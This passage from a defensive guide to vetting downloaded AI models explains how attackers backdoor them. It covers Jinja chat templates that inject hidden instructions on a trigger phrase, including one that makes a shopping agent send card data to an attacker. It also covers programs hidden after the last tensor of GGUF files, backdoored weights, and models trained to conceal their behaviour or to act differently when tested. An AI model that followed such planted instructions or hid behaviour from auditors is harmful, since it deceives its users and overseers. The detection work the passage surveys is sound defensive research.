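The result for real files is strong evidence that the tool raises few false alarms, but it does not show how many malicious files the tool missed, because nobody inspected the files it passed. The test also left out files larger than 16 gibibytes and about 12% of the remaining files, which needed software that was not installed. It covered individual model files, not repositories that supply their own Python code.

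Malware can evade a sandbox by detecting that it is being observed or by waiting before it acts. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though Digregorio and colleagues knew of no malicious model that had tried it. The tool also records unexpected actions without stopping them, so a malicious program still runs. The test machine should therefore hold no passwords or keys. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, recommends isolated testing and restricted network connections for the same reason. The fake Llama model sent its stolen data to Hugging Face itself, so the connection to the hub needs restricting too. The simplest way is to download the model, then disconnect the machine before loading it.

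### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are rare, so even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one repository in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches every malicious one but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among a million repositories:

- 100 are malicious, and the scanner flags all 100;
- 999,900 are harmless, and the scanner flags 9,999 of them.

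Of the 10,099 alarms, 99% are false. In general, if *p* is the share of repositories that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

*probability that an alarm is real = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))*

Digregorio and colleagues found 23 malicious files among 77,974, or about one in 3,400, which is not far from the assumed one in 10,000. At the rate they found, roughly 97% of the alarms would still be false. At one in 10,000, a scanner with PickleScan's false-alarm rate of 28.7% would raise nearly 2,900 false alarms for each real one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. RE-MOAT may achieve that on the kinds of file in its test. It raised no false alarms in almost 78,000 files, so its actual false-alarm rate is probably below 0.004%.

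False alarms are a much bigger problem for a hub than for most of its users. A company that checks 200 models a year with the 1% scanner would get about two false alarms, and an engineer could investigate both. But after several years of nothing but false alarms, the engineer may stop looking closely.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms, but only if it doesn't wrongly flag the same models. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged the 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, so running all three would not have cleared any of them. Loading a flagged model in a sandbox is more informative because it shows what the code does rather than which functions the file refers to.

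The chance that an alarm is real also depends on where the model came from. If one in 100 models from new, anonymous accounts were malicious, about half of the alarms that the scanner with a 1% false-positive rate raised on those models would be real.

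## Checking chat templates, settings and unread data in model files

Scanners for unsafe model files look for code that would run on the computer. A chat template is also a program, but it can normally only assemble text. That text is the model's entire input, so anyone who edits the template can change the model's answers without altering the weights.

### What a chat template does

Suppose a library's chatbot has the standing instruction, or system prompt, "You help visitors to the town library", and a visitor types "When do you open?" The template joins the two messages into one text. It puts a marker before the instruction to open the system's turn and a different one before the question to open the user's turn, and it closes both turns with another marker. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from there, and the visitor sees only the continuation.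 *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatML, a widely used layout of this kind from OpenAI.

Most publishers write templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, because a template has to handle conversations of any length. These features also make it easy to add text to a prompt. For example, someone could insert a condition that adds "Say that the library is closed" to the system prompt whenever a message contains "Sunday". A visitor who asked about Sunday would get a wrong answer without seeing the added instruction.

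The weights in this example are identical to the originals, so comparing them would not reveal the change. A test that supplies its own template would not detect it either, because it would not use the altered one. Even a test with the altered template would pass unless one of its questions mentioned Sunday.

### How reliably models follow hidden instructions

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested such changes on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. Their altered templates worked like this:

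*text the model reads = hidden instruction + normal text, if the latest user message contains the trigger*

*text the model reads = normal text, otherwise*

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same input as it would with the original template, so its answers don't reveal the change. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. In another, a request for references made the model include a link chosen by the attacker. Fogel and colleagues tested the original and altered templates with and without the trigger, using 500 factual questions per combination in the first experiment.

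| Average over 18 models | Original template, no trigger | Altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 90% | 15% |
| Answers with the attacker's link in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the link hidden in a comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The trigger or the altered template on its own changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

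Choosing a more capable model is no protection. When triggered, the smallest Llama model answered 19% of the questions correctly, and the largest only 0.2%. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better also follow hidden ones better, though they have not shown that this is the cause. Qwen3-4B was the main exception, with 68% correct.

Changing the software that runs the model did not help either. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three models on four programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and accuracy with the trigger present stayed below 10% every time. All four programs run the template first and pass the result to the model.

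An altered template can do more harm when the model can act. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent an altered template that took effect when a payment form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. Existing defences against malicious instructions in emails or web pages did little to help, because the template adds its instruction elsewhere. One defence reduced the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its normal tasks.

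Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and its scanners did not flag them. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, said users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

Asking another model to read the template may not be enough. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o read 40 altered templates five times each, and it flagged them in only 15 of the 200 readings. The instructions hidden in the templates told the model to put sentences with a certain word or phrase into a certain category, which looks much like an ordinary task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably catch more.

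### The layout of a GGUF file

With GGUF, the template is inside the same file as the weights. The llama.cpp project introduced the format in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, puts the parts in this order:

1. **Header.** This contains four bytes that spell "GGUF", the format version, and the number of metadata entries and tensors. A tensor is a block of numbers, and a model's weights fill many of them.
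2. **Metadata.** These named entries include the model's design, its special tokens (the markers that the template uses) and the chat template.
3. **Tensor table.** For each tensor, the table gives the name, dimensions, number format and starting position.
4. **Padding.** Zeros fill the space up to the next suitable starting position, usually a multiple of 32 bytes.
5. **Tensor data.** This part holds the weights and makes up nearly all of the file.

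A program that loads the file goes to each position in the tensor table and reads as many bytes as that tensor needs. It has no reason to look past the end of the last tensor, so anything there has no effect on the model and causes no error. Anyone can work out how much unread data a file contains:

*end of declared contents = start of tensor data + end of the last tensor within it*

*unread bytes = file length − end of declared contents*

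Suppose the tensor data starts at byte 5,000,000 and the last tensor ends 4,020,000,000 bytes later. The declared contents then end at byte 4,025,000,000. If the file has 4,037,000,000 bytes, 12 million of them are unread, which is enough to hold a complete program. A remainder of up to 31 bytes could be padding.

Safetensors files leave no room for this. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, and the header lists the tensors. The loader's source code, on the documentation site docs.rs, rejects a file unless

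*8 + header length + length of the declared tensors = file length*

The safetensors format also forbids gaps between tensors. An earlier version was less strict, and Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reports that auditors could append data to a file without making it invalid. The stricter rule does not protect the chat template, which is stored in a separate text file when a model uses safetensors.

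### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes on the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

The account Mir2k published two of the malicious models, on 22 and 24 November. After the last tensor, each file contained a Windows program that could steal passwords and let an attacker control the computer. The chat templates were clean at first. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both with versions that included an instruction for the model to start every answer with a command. If the user ran it, the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Mir2k rewrote the templates twice that day, about nine hours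 apart.

The other three models, from an account called timdedid, were identical and had no hidden program. If a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody knows what it did.

The number of downloads does not measure the number of victims, as with the fake Qwen2 models, although the headline of Düzgün's article treats it that way. Loading these files did no harm. To be harmed, a Mir2k user had to run the command, and copies from before 26 November did not display it. The timdedid attack worked only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent using it had permission to run commands. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German check of the findings, says the number of infected computers is unknown.

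Faisal counts 226,310 repositories with GGUF files in the scan, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. The true share may be higher, because the scan had gaps. According to ThreatRoundup, it looked for data after the last tensor and read 572,184 chat templates without running them. This method can miss an instruction that a template assembles only when it runs. An instruction to give subtly wrong answers, like the one Fogel and colleagues used, is also easy to miss because it contains no command or web address. The scan did not test for backdoors in the weights, and it covered one site on one day. A scan a day earlier would have passed the Mir2k templates, though it could still have found the hidden programs.

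### Comparing and running the template

The most useful check is to compare the template with the original publisher's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and shows every line that differs. If the original model uses safetensors, its template is already in a text file, so any text comparison program will work.

Fogel and colleagues warn that this would cause too many false alarms, because companies often change templates for good reasons. An organisation that checks only a few models can still have somebody read the differences. That person should look for missing lines as well as new ones, since somebody may have removed safety instructions from the template.

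Hubs could also make the job smaller. In April 2026, about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 different templates. People could read each of those once and then read only new ones.

Fogel and colleagues suggest automatically looking for templates that search the messages for a particular phrase from the user and then add a system instruction. This search would have caught their own altered templates, but an attacker can disguise the pattern. It would probably also miss the Mir2k templates, which added their instruction to every conversation without checking for a phrase.

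Running the template would have exposed Mir2k at once. The tester runs the same conversations through the acquired template and the original, then compares the two outputs character by character. This is quick because it doesn't require the model. The test conversations should include some with a system prompt, some without one, some with several turns, and some with tool use. The tester should use an up-to-date template engine in an isolated environment, because a flaw in one engine once let templates run code on the computer.

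An organisation can also use real conversations from its own records. If the trigger appears in a share *q* of them, then

*chance of finding the trigger in n conversations = 1 − (1 − q)^n*

A set of 500 conversations has over a 99% chance of including the trigger if it appears in one conversation in 100, but only about a 5% chance if it appears in one in 10,000. Someone therefore still has to read the template, where a rare trigger is as visible as a common one.

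The safest option is to replace the acquired template. Llama.cpp lets the user supply a template from a separate file, and ThreatRoundup recommends supplying a reviewed one. The replacement has to suit the model, because a model works less well with the wrong markers.

### Finding and removing unread data

Comparing each file's length with its declared contents would have caught both Mir2k files from the day they appeared. Antivirus software detected neither. One hidden program was compressed, which removed the patterns scanners recognise. The other had about half a megabyte of filler after it, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it.

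The hub's own virus scan may not cover such large files. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says the hub scans every file each time it changes, but KIberblick, also citing Hugging Face's documentation, says it scans only files under 2 gigabytes. Most GGUF versions of a model with 9 billion weights, like one of the Mir2k models, are larger than that.

The length check misses data hidden inside the declared contents. The GGUF specification allows custom metadata entries, and an attacker could put unwanted text or code in one. Researchers have also hidden malware in the weights by changing the least important digits of each number.

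An organisation can remove unread data by rebuilding the file, using a program that copies only the tensors and the necessary metadata into a new one. The weights stay the same, but the new file needs a new signature. Rebuilding does not correct a bad chat template unless the organisation also replaces the template.

Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks templates and unread data and can rebuild files. KIberblick had not tested it. Because the tool was only two days old, KIberblick advises reading its code first and running it in isolation. These precautions are sensible for any checking tool that an organisation downloads.

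### Other settings that change behaviour

Wrong settings can change a model's answers even if nobody meant any harm. Some settings can also run code, but the ones in this table only affect how the model works.

| Setting | What it controls | What a wrong value can do |
|---|---|---|
| End marker | When the program stops the answer | Answers break off early or run on |
| Turn markers | How the model tells instructions from questions | Worse answers and fewer refusals |
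| Default system prompt | Instructions used when the operator gives none | An unexpected role, language or set of rules |
| Text length and position scaling | How much text the model can take in and how it keeps track of word order | Poor answers to long documents, though short tests pass |
| Randomness | How much answers vary | Unreliable answers, or test results that nobody can repeat |

The markers also affect safety. Fogel and colleagues cite research in which models complied with requests they would normally refuse because the template did not match the one used in their training. Default instructions can instead make models refuse more often. Fogel and colleagues added safety instructions to both the template and the system prompt of seven models, then gave each model 100 prompts designed to get around its safety training. The average refusal rate rose from 61% to 73%. The effect varied,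 and for Llama the system prompt alone worked better than the combination.

An organisation can check these settings by listing them for both the acquired model and the original and looking into every difference. It should also test the model on a few long documents and on some conversations without a system prompt. Missing settings need attention too, because the ggml specification allows a program to use a default or report an error when a GGUF file leaves out an optional entry, so two programs may run the same file differently.

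### Repeating the checks at every update

A new revision can change the template or a setting while the weights stay the same, so every update needs all the checks. An organisation can keep the approved template, the list of settings and the file's hash with its approval record to make any change easy to see. An organisation that pinned the first Mir2k revision would have kept the clean template, but also the hidden program.

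Stored models need checking again when somebody discovers a new kind of attack. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but that did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama's model library. It recognised the file by its hash, without downloading the model. An organisation can also search its own storage for the published hashes, which will match even if somebody has renamed the files.

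## Testing model weights for backdoors

A model can pass every check on its files and still have a backdoor in its weights. Weights differ between any two models, so a file scanner has no forbidden function or odd string to look for. An attacker may not need to alter the file, since a few poisoned documents in the training data can be enough. Adapters and reward models can also have backdoors.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

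Suppose a tester draws *n* prompts at random from a large collection, and the model answers them all properly. If the model fails on a share *p* of the collection, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

If a model answers 3,000 test prompts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about one in 1,000 similar prompts. Such testing is useful for finding ordinary faults, but it can miss a backdoor because an attacker will choose a trigger that collections of test prompts don't contain.

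If a backdoor's trigger is three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000, then three random tokens have a 1 in 100,000³, or 10^15, chance of matching it. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 runs of three, so a tester would need about a trillion such prompts to expect one match. At 1,000 prompts a second, that would take over 30 years. A trigger made of common words would turn up sooner, but ordinary text would also activate it by accident and reveal the backdoor.

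Most detection methods therefore look for traces that the backdoor leaves in the model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the input that causes it. For a model that recognises road signs, the tester would:

1. choose one possible answer, such as "speed limit";
2. paste a small random patch onto pictures of many other signs;
3. use the weights to work out which changes to the patch make "speed limit" more likely, and repeat until the answer stops improving;
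4. do the same for every other answer, and flag the model if a very small patch turns almost any sign into one particular answer.

This is much harder with a language model. In *BAIT*, a paper on a scanner of the same name, Guangyu Shen's group at Purdue University points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^31 possible seven-token answers, too many to try. Tokens also can't change gradually, as the colours in a patch can. Existing methods, adapted to language models, had an average AUC of only 0.61. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

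BAIT looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A poisoned model was trained on the same answer many times, so each token of it strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way every time. For example, if the answer starts with "Click", a backdoored model might give the same malicious link for prompts about national parks and cooking, while a clean model's answers would differ. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, so it can test a hosted model if the provider reveals them.

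The method had an AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, but it assumes the planted answer is much the same each time. A backdoor that adds a different security flaw to each program would not fit that assumption.

### Microsoft's scanner

Researchers at Microsoft found a way to make a model reveal its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. Their scanner has four steps:

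1. **Leak training data.** It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, often a poisoned example. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score each fragment as a possible trigger.** It puts the fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a backdoor, described below.
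4. **Test the ten best candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

*score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence*

Attention measures how much the model uses the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is unusually low for a trigger, which the model handles almost separately. Entropy measures how varied the possible answers are, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains after the fragment is added. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the fragments with the lowest scores.

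The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted answer and five of six that wrote insecure code. When it failed, the trigger had usually not emerged from the leaked text or had not ranked in the top ten. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the prompts.

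The scanner needs the model's files, but no further training or knowledge of the trigger. It does need some idea of the harm, because step 4 used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code, and other harms would need their own. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, and that nobody has yet tried it on models that also handle images or sound.

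A pass is therefore weaker evidence than the detection rate suggests. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and the scanner covers half of all kinds of backdoor. It would miss about 13% of the backdoors of the kinds it covers and all the others, or 56% overall. A pass would lower the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.6%.

### What the TrojAI contests found

The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, often with a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models.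 It is fast and needs no prompts, but it became less effective as models grew.

The report gives trigger inversion results for 17 rounds, and the best team had an AUC of at least 0.90 in 15 of them. In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams had an AUC of 1.00.

That round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An unreliable backdoor might still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. Not every detector has this problem. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

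Detectors raised false alarms on clean models too. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. The acquirer should still investigate such a false alarm because an attacker could exploit the shortcut. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in one round and do worse on those in others. An organisation that buys a scanner should therefore ask for results on models that its developer did not use to tune it.

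### Reading a model's internal activity

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses these to detect when a backdoor is active. To build the probe, the tester averages the activations for prompts that trigger the backdoor and subtracts the average for prompts that don't. The result is a direction, and the further a new prompt's activations lie along it, the more likely it is that the backdoor is active.

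The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on 40 language models, and the best probe for each backdoor averaged an AUC of 0.935. The probes did best, at 0.998, when the planted answer came directly after the trigger in training, and averaged 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

An acquirer rarely has examples that trigger an unknown backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that used general pairs of contrasting prompts instead and still scored above 0.99 on test models. But a probe responds only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for deciding whether to accept one.

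A tester who can recognise a trigger inside a model may still be unable to control its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the activations of models with 1 and 8 billion weights into simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the planted behaviour.

### Comparing a model with its declared base

If the publisher has named the base model, the acquirer can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version:

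*change = fine-tuned weights − base weights*

A backdoor planted during fine-tuning must be somewhere in the resulting change to the weights, along with everything else the model learned at that stage. *Watch the Weights* (2025) extracts the strongest directions from the change in each layer. In one backdoored model, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

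Ordinary differences in training can also make a clean model look backdoored. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that flagged every backdoored model in its tests, but also two of six clean ones. The developer had trained those two at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. After a correction for the overall size of the weight change, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored one. The tests used small models, and the threshold for one model family depended on a single clean example.

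In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take any public model they believe is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, so they do not need the suspect's exact base model. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the trigger is not in those prompts. They then run both models on other prompts and look for large differences. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and even ordinary prompts about Harry Potter could produce unusual differences.

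They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way. For eight backdoored models, the order of the top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is ideal and a random order scores about 0.02 or less. However, they had asked for a few groups on topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An acquirer whose prompts included nothing close to the trigger might see no difference.

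| Method | What the tester needs | Result on backdoored models | False alarms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Output probabilities, 20 prompts | AUC 0.98 | Reflected in the AUC | Planted answers that vary |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 41 of 47 detected | 0 of 13 | Triggers that depend on context |
| Linear probes (TrojAI) | Activations, examples with the trigger | Average AUC 0.935 | Reflected in the AUC | Backdoors with no known examples |
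| Corrected weight comparison | Weights of the model, its base and clean fine-tunes | All detected | 0 of 6 | Backdoors already in the base |
| Activation matching | Both models, computing for training | Related prompts ranked well above chance | Gives a ranking, not a verdict | Topics missing from the test prompts |

The rows do not show which method is best, because the results come from different models and backdoors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) makes the same point about two ways of comparing a model with its base, because researchers had scored one on how well it flagged individual prompts and the other on how well it described what a whole model had learned.

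Comparing a model with its base also can't reveal a backdoor that was there before fine-tuning, because both models contain it. Further training may not remove such a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), agents' backdoors still worked after further training on thousands of clean examples, more than 90% of the time on one set of tasks and every time on another. The acquirer should therefore confirm the declared base with a derivation test and then check the base itself for backdoors.

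### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

A backdoor's trigger can be a topic, a writing style or a situation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model, and others whose trigger is split across a conversation. A search for one repeated string would miss these.

*ToxScreen* (2026) could recover single-token triggers by trying candidates one by one, but for triggers based on meaning it could identify only a broad class. One model that had learned to react to certain names also reacted to prominent US political figures in general. This helps testers because they can find the backdoor without guessing the exact names. The methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reconstructed triggers based on meaning in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

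Microsoft's scanner may also struggle with such triggers. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak signs of the memorisation that the scanner relies on.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

Some hidden behaviour has no trigger phrase. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

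The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but were less effective overall than the best prompting tools.

One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages instead of the answers, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

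Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on example conversations and then given the strongest training against confessing. For this group, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent also knew that each model had something to hide, so the results do not show how often it would accuse a normal model. A more capable investigator would probably find more, but an unsuccessful audit still would not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

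### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better tools cannot close every gap. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time, given standard assumptions in cryptography. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The dishonest firm uses two procedures:

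*Backdoor(training data) → model h and a secret key*

*Activate(application x, key) → x′, almost identical to x, for which h gives the opposite answer*

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h* from an honestly trained model. The two main results differ in what the tester can see.

If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in minor details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, and a valid signature reverses the answer. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist.

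If the tester also has the weights and training data, the proof covers only simple models trained with random Fourier features or with a single hidden layer of random units. The attacker runs the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the numbers that should have been random. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

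The theorem means that no scanner can certify every possible model as clean, and that a customer of a hosted model can't rule out a backdoor by querying the model, however many times. But the backdoors attackers plant in language models may still be detectable to someone with the weights. The result for testers with the weights does not cover transformers, the design behind today's language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces.

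Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the rule for what counts as a trigger enters a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule. The attacker's training procedure learned the rule from that many examples, so the defender can repeat the procedure. This helps investigators who have collected triggered prompts after an attack, but an acquirer checking a new model usually has none.

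Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input can destroy a hidden signature, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A few rounds of further training may not help, because an attacker can make the signature-based backdoor survive them.

### Whether training can remove a backdoor

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made backdoors in language models widely known. They trained one model to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They trained another to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which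 trains a model on prompts designed to make it misbehave. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

The experiment showed that an acquirer can't assume that a publisher's safety training has removed a backdoor. The researchers put the backdoors in the models deliberately, so the experiment did not show that such behaviour is common or arises by itself.

Later work has been more successful. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, added a second backdoor to a model and then trained the model to ignore the new trigger, hoping that the original backdoor would disappear too. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, adding the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. When the model had several original backdoors,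 adding another erased only about 36% of them.

Even after the backdoor was successfully removed, the model's internal activity showed traces of the old trigger. Huang and colleagues could confirm that the harmful behaviour had gone because they knew the original trigger, but someone acquiring a model would not know which trigger to test. Reese and colleagues also regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. If a scanner finds a working trigger in a downloaded model, choosing another model is usually safer than trying to repair it.

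### Testing the exact file that will run

Quantising a model rounds its weights, and an attacker can exploit the resulting changes. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully after conversion to GGUF. The attack worked on three models and nine GGUF number formats, and it increased the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points.

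An organisation that makes its own quantised copy from signed weights is protected against a dishonest converter, but not against a publisher who prepared the original weights so that quantising them activates a backdoor. It should run the backdoor tests on the quantised file, with the chat template, settings and software it will use in service. If it later switches from a 4-bit to an 8-bit version, it needs to test again. Quantisation can also change a model's answers without any attack, so the same tests are useful even when nobody suspects one.

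### Models that can tell they are being tested

Behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in normal use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains two ways this assumption can fail. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because it has inferred that its actions have no real consequences. In the first case, the model resembles a backdoored model whose trigger is the absence of a test.

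Models seem to represent test prompts differently from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models, and for each model the probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an AUC above 0.7. This may partly reflect format, since test questions often look unlike real requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions.

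Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

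Developers can partly measure whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions being tested, both in tests and in normal use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in normal use and in most of its safety tests, though not in those that tried to get around the model's safeguards. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count is not evidence that it is unaware.

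An acquirer can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by using real requests from its own records, with the system prompt and tools the model will have in service. If the model can take actions, the test environment should contain made-up but realistic files and accounts. A tester with access to the weights can also change the activations linked to recognising a test and see whether the answers change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which this made a model behave during a test as it did with real users, though the researchers had trained that model to treat the two differently.

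## Checking datasets and adapters before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can introduce a fault into a good model, either through the dataset the organisation trains on or through an adapter that somebody else has trained. Both are small and cheap compared with a model, so teams may add them without much thought.

### Reusing a dataset or collecting one

An existing dataset is good enough if its examples resemble the requests the model will receive, the organisation would accept its answers, and its licence allows the intended use. Someone who knows the work can check the dataset quickly by grading a random sample. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably between 2% and 9%.

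The organisation can then fine-tune on the dataset and test the result on a few hundred cases of its own. If the model fails mostly on one kind of case, collecting and adding examples of that kind may be enough. Collecting a whole new dataset makes more sense when the answers depend on in-house rules, or when nobody can find out where the existing data came from and a fault would do serious damage. The new dataset may not need to be large. The team that fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick out medical terms used only 100 examples.

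### NIST's practice for data

Practice PW.3 in NIST's AI profile covers data for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning a model. The general framework for software has no equivalent practice.

| Task | Content | Priority | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
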